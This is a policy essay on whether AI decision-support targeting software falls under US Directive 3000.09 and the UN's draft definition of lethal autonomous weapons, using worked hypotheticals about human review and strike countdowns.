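Software that recommends targets carries no explosives, so the armament test leaves it outside Directive 3000.09, even though its recommendations can get people killed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares such software with autonomous weapons. It calls the software a decision-support system, meaning a computer tool that gives people information for decisions they make themselves.

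### Where decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

Decision-support software can describe a situation (flagging a vehicle in a video), predict what will happen next (forecasting where a military column will go) or recommend an action. Blanchard and Bruun divide targeting into four phases, and autonomous weapons have a role in only one.

| Phase of targeting | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support software |
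|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | None | Little so far, though computer war games may influence the goals |
| Listing targets and choosing weapons | None | Nominates and ranks targets, suggests munitions, estimates harm to civilians |
| Carrying out the attack | Identifies, selects and engages the target | Tracks targets and alerts the operator |
| Assessing the result | None | Helps estimate the damage |

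Users of an autonomous weapon make a general decision in advance, such as "attack radars in this area", and the weapon applies it to a particular radar. With decision support, a person decides about the particular target, using information the software has already filtered. Blanchard and Bruun consider this influence on judgment the more complex and wide-ranging of the two effects.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier attacks it unless something intervenes. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, a person still has to believe it and act on it. How much this extra step protects the passengers depends on the person. If the software wrongly nominates 20 buses as targets, a reviewer who catches 18 of the mistakes leaves two wrong strikes, while one who trusts the software too much and catches only two leaves 18. With the second reviewer, the software is,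 in Blanchard and Bruun's phrase, a "de facto" autonomous weapon.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can both fail because of poor or deliberately corrupted data, or because the surroundings differ from those their designers expected, and it is often hard to find out why. The safeguards differ. For an autonomous weapon, an army can limit where it operates, for how long and against which types of target, and give an operator a way to stop it. For decision support, the army has to make sure that users can challenge or ignore the output.

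The same law of war applies to autonomous weapons and decision-support software, and responsibility stays with people and states. The user of an autonomous weapon judges whether an attack is lawful before switching the weapon on, so that judgment may be out of date by the time it attacks. With decision-support software, the user judges at the time of the attack, and the difficulty is how far they may rely on the software's output.

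States have not settled whether targeting software needs a legal review of its own. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" and that software which influences how forces use weapons is a "method", so both need review.

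Some systems move from one category to the other when their operating mode changes. In manual mode, a Patriot battery finds and selects a target, and a person decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the same equipment also fires without a person deciding. Blanchard and Bruun therefore want officials to look at how an army has set the system up, including what it is connected to and who can authorise what.

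### Why each use needs its own assessment

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stop Saying "AI"*, arguing that nobody should criticise or regulate "military AI" as if it were one thing. They survey systems from missile guidance to office chatbots and find different problems in each. Face-recognition software may misidentify people, and do so more often for some groups. Software that transcribes intercepted Russian radio traffic may instead misread a harmless local expression as a threat.

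They also observe that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make the same mistake, and that only the use of the output differs. If software wrongly labels a farm as an ammunition dump, the error may spoil a weekly briefing, or it may put the farm on a strike list. An army that starts using the briefing tool to nominate targets should therefore assess it again, even if the code hasn't changed.

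Wood and colleagues give the example of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 image frames. They calculate that these would make about four to nine hours of film, and question whether that is enough. Running time is a poor measure, since neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical, while each selected still can show a different tank. But they are right to ask what the training covered, which readers can't tell from the term "AI-enabled" on a brochure.

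Officials still need categories, at least to decide which systems should get the most demanding assessment. If they were required only to judge each program on its merits, they could approve programs with little scrutiny when examining them was inconvenient.

### The argument for treating command software as a weapon

Bondar and Mande, in their CSIS paper on defining autonomy, think the present categories miss the software that directs drones. Their argument has four steps:

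1. The US definition depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and not on what the system is made of.
2. Command software can already combine sensor data, assign targets and determine when and what to strike, and it will soon do so without an operator.
3. Such software is therefore an autonomous weapon.
4. The rules for autonomous weapons should therefore cover it.

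They would extend the term to "any agent", in a munition or in the software commanding it, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator".

The first step is right about selecting and engaging, but it leaves out that the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a program on a server is unarmed. Bondar and Mande could answer that the computer inside a drone is unarmed too, and belongs to a weapon only because a wire connects it to the detonator. A server 50 kilometres away that sends the same signal by radio has the same effect. The US military's dictionary has long defined a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment they need. That definition supports treating the software and the drones it directs as one weapon system, but not treating unconnected software as a weapon.

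The second step uses "assign targets" for two different jobs. Software may match ten drones to ten targets that people have chosen, or it may choose the targets itself. Matching is already possible, and the directive treats it as semi-autonomous. There is less public evidence for choosing, because none of the main command systems is known to pick a target and order the strike without a person. Bondar and Mande write that the software will act without an operator "soon" and, elsewhere, that it will "eventually" make decisions across the whole kill chain, but they name no system that is about to do so. Their figure that drones carry out 80 percent of strike missions shows how much such software could control, but it doesn't show how close the software is to choosing targets.

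But their conclusion about the rules does not need such a strong premise. Palantir's platform can reportedly run some steps automatically until a person approves a target, and removing that human approval would take little engineering. The directive also requires senior approval before formal development begins, so a definition that covered the software only after someone had fielded it would come too late.

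The case for including the software is stronger when different offices buy the weapon and the software. Suppose one office buys drones that attack whatever target they are given, and another buys software that finds tanks and sends their locations to the drones. The drone office regards its product as semi-autonomous because the drone never chooses its target, and the software office's product has no warhead. Neither office asks for senior review, although together the two products attack tanks that no person has selected. The drone office would be misreading the directive, which defines an operator as a person, but someone would have to examine the two products together to notice the error.

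Bondar and Mande note that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires the AI systems themselves to be controllable. They argue that a definition that covers only the munition would leave out the layer where the lethal decision is made.

### Tan's answer, and the trouble with maps and radios

In the Just Security essay, Tan argues that the Pentagon should tighten its definitions without replacing them, by specifying how closely bounded a target group has to be and where newer uses of AI belong. One example is "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps and propose options to commanders. It is unclear how the directive classifies these systems. Tan also accepts that autonomy may come to depend on a network of connected platforms, which would make any definition based on individual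 weapons harder to apply.

Bondar and Mande would agree with much of this. They differ from Tan mainly on what makes a system autonomous. Tan's definition depends partly on the choice to let the system act alone, so a drone that could attack by itself but always waits for approval is operating as a semi-autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande's definition depends only on what the system can do.

If targeting software is classified by what it can do, almost any program with a data link to a weapon might count as capable of attacking alone, because human approval of attacks is often a single setting. But if only the chosen setting matters, a commander could turn decision support into an autonomous weapon in a minute, without buying anything. A reasonable compromise is to classify software by the modes its users can reach and require new approval to unlock an automatic mode. The directive already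 forbids using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously without approval, so this would extend an existing rule to software.

Bondar and Mande also claim, much more broadly, that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". A mislabeled map, a radio, a weather forecast or a staff officer's memo can all lead to a kill, and the officer is an agent in the ordinary sense of the word.

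A scope this wide would overwhelm the reviewers. If each of the 40 applications on the US Army's new command network were updated every two weeks, there would be 1,040 updates a year. Even if only one in 20 were important enough for senior review, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have one to review each week, in addition to the actual weapons, and they would probably start approving updates without reading them.

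Bondar and Mande's formal definition is narrower and largely avoids this objection, because a map does not select targets and a radio only transmits a selection. One way to apply the definition is to imagine that everybody leaves the headquarters once the system is running. If the system goes on to attack new targets, it is an autonomous weapon. Maps, radios and staff work do not count as autonomous weapons under this test, because none of them would lead to new attacks with nobody there.

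The test does not catch a reviewer who stays at her desk and approves everything, but classifying her software as a weapon would not make her more careful. She needs time, information and the authority to refuse, and an army can require those without changing the definition of a weapon. Bondar and Mande could reply that definitions decide which tests are compulsory, and that software outside the directive may never be tested against an enemy's attempts to fool it. That is a good reason to extend the directive's realistic testing to software that nominates targets, but a weaker reason to send all such software through senior review.

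### Three versions of the same program

In a hypothetical case, software monitors a valley using reconnaissance drones and nominates one vehicle a minute for attack over an hour. Six of the 60 vehicles are civilian. One officer needs two minutes to check each nomination, and she catches every mistake among those she checks.

In the first case, the software only ranks the vehicles, and no strike happens until the operator approves it. In an hour she checks 30 of the 60 vehicles, refuses the three that are civilian and approves attacks on the other 27. This is decision support, and the drones that carry out her orders are semi-autonomous. If her screen fails, the attacks stop. The weak point is the queue of 30 vehicles still unchecked, because a commander who wants all 60 decided within the hour leaves her only one minute for each check, which takes two.

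Now the army adds a countdown. Each nomination becomes an order after five minutes unless she cancels it. She checks 30 as before and cancels three, but the other 30 become orders before she can check them. The result is 57 attacks, including three on civilian vehicles, although the software's ability to recognise vehicles has not changed. If her screen fails and the countdown keeps running, all 60 vehicles come under attack.

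With the countdown, the software and its drones form an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive, since they need nothing further from her to attack. Her not cancelling can fairly be taken as consent for the vehicles she has examined, but not for the ones she never reached. Engineers could reduce the danger by pausing the countdown whenever her screen disconnects or she is still busy with another vehicle.

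A countdown makes more sense against incoming missiles, when the crew may die if nobody acts. The directive draws roughly this distinction when it exempts supervised defence from senior review, and the exemption would not cover the valley.

In the last version, nobody sees the nominations. At midnight a commander authorises attacks on tanks until 4 a.m. in a box ten kilometres wide, with at most 12 drones and no strikes within 500 metres of the village. The software matches sightings to drones and sends each drone its target. The drones do not choose their targets and the server holds no explosives, but together they attack tanks that no person has selected, so the combined system is autonomous. The commander's limits do not make it semi-autonomous, because a type of target inside an area is not a specific target group. If she had listed 12 particular launchers that a reconnaissance drone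 was keeping in view, and let the software assign the drones to them, the system would be semi-autonomous.

Her limits do matter for safety. If each drone can attack only once, the software can make at most 12 mistakes before 4 a.m., whereas the countdown has no such limit. An unsupervised system with tight limits may therefore harm fewer civilians than a supervised one that acts faster than its supervisor can follow. But the commander assessed the box at midnight, and a column of refugees may enter it at 3 a.m. Somebody would have to watch for such changes and be able to call off the drones.

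### The overdue rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated directive, and ordered a review every year after that. By early December no revised text appeared to be public. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but according to the public record, the 2023 version is still in effect.

Bondar and Mande welcome the fixed schedule, the directive's first. Yearly review would let officials correct a definition that turned out too broad or too narrow. It could also be hard on developers, because a program that takes three years from first approval to fielding might be subject to three different definitions.

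The new text could cover most of the cases above without redefining autonomy. It could require one office to review software together with the weapons it can command. It could also treat a change from "approve" to "cancel" as a substantial modification. Tan's clearer limits on target groups would then settle whether software had received a list of targets or only a description of them.

### The working definition at the United Nations

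The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. The treaty's group of experts works from a draft that the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revises after each round. In its 18 December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention.

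On this wording, networked components can fall under the definition. If a server selects tanks for drones to attack, the server and the drones are weapons and components working as one system, wherever the server is. The definition does not cover software without a weapon, or a program whose results an officer reads over the radio to a gun crew. Cases between these are harder, such as when software loads coordinates straight into a gun and a soldier only has to press a button. The quoted phrase does not specify how closely the parts must be integrated.

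*CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which follows the talks, quotes an earlier draft in which "lethal" refers to the capacity to kill a person. A system with that capacity would count as lethal even if its users used it only against empty trucks.

The wording may have changed after December. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another version from June 2026 and suggestions from the chair, dated 31 August, that cover only the defining paragraph. The group adopted its final report at the end of the session. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128 and reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public.

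Shortly before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a system's purpose or primary function. Under the chair's reading, a Patriot battery in manual mode might count, and so might ranking software whose users have switched off its automatic mode. This is stricter than US practice, where the approval rules depend on how the owners intend to use a weapon.

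The chair treated groups of targets much as the American glossary does. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined, such as a particular formation. A system that selects targets within a category on its own still falls under the definition. The definition would therefore cover the software that searches for tanks within a set area, but probably not the software that divides up 12 listed launchers.

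A weapon is not illegal just because it meets the definition. Turkey's delegate said for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On Turkey's reading, a commander could use the tank-hunting software if she obeyed the existing law of war.

States then had to decide what to do with the text. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft ready in 2028. Seven countries wanted 25 days and a draft in 2027.

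On 21 November the convention's members agreed to start developing rules and gave the experts two years to draw up a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a measure that 163 support.

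No separate negotiations cover decision-support software. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options: adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or discussing it only within broader talks on military AI. Negotiators in the existing talks have a decade of experience with human control over machines, but decision support also covers supply, maintenance and forecasting, which could take up much of the experts' two years. In a separate process, negotiators would need time to agree on its subject, and their rules could conflict with those on autonomous weapons in cases like the countdown. The experts could avoid much of that conflict by defining "functionally integrated" precisely enough to show when software that sends targets to a weapon becomes part of that weapon.
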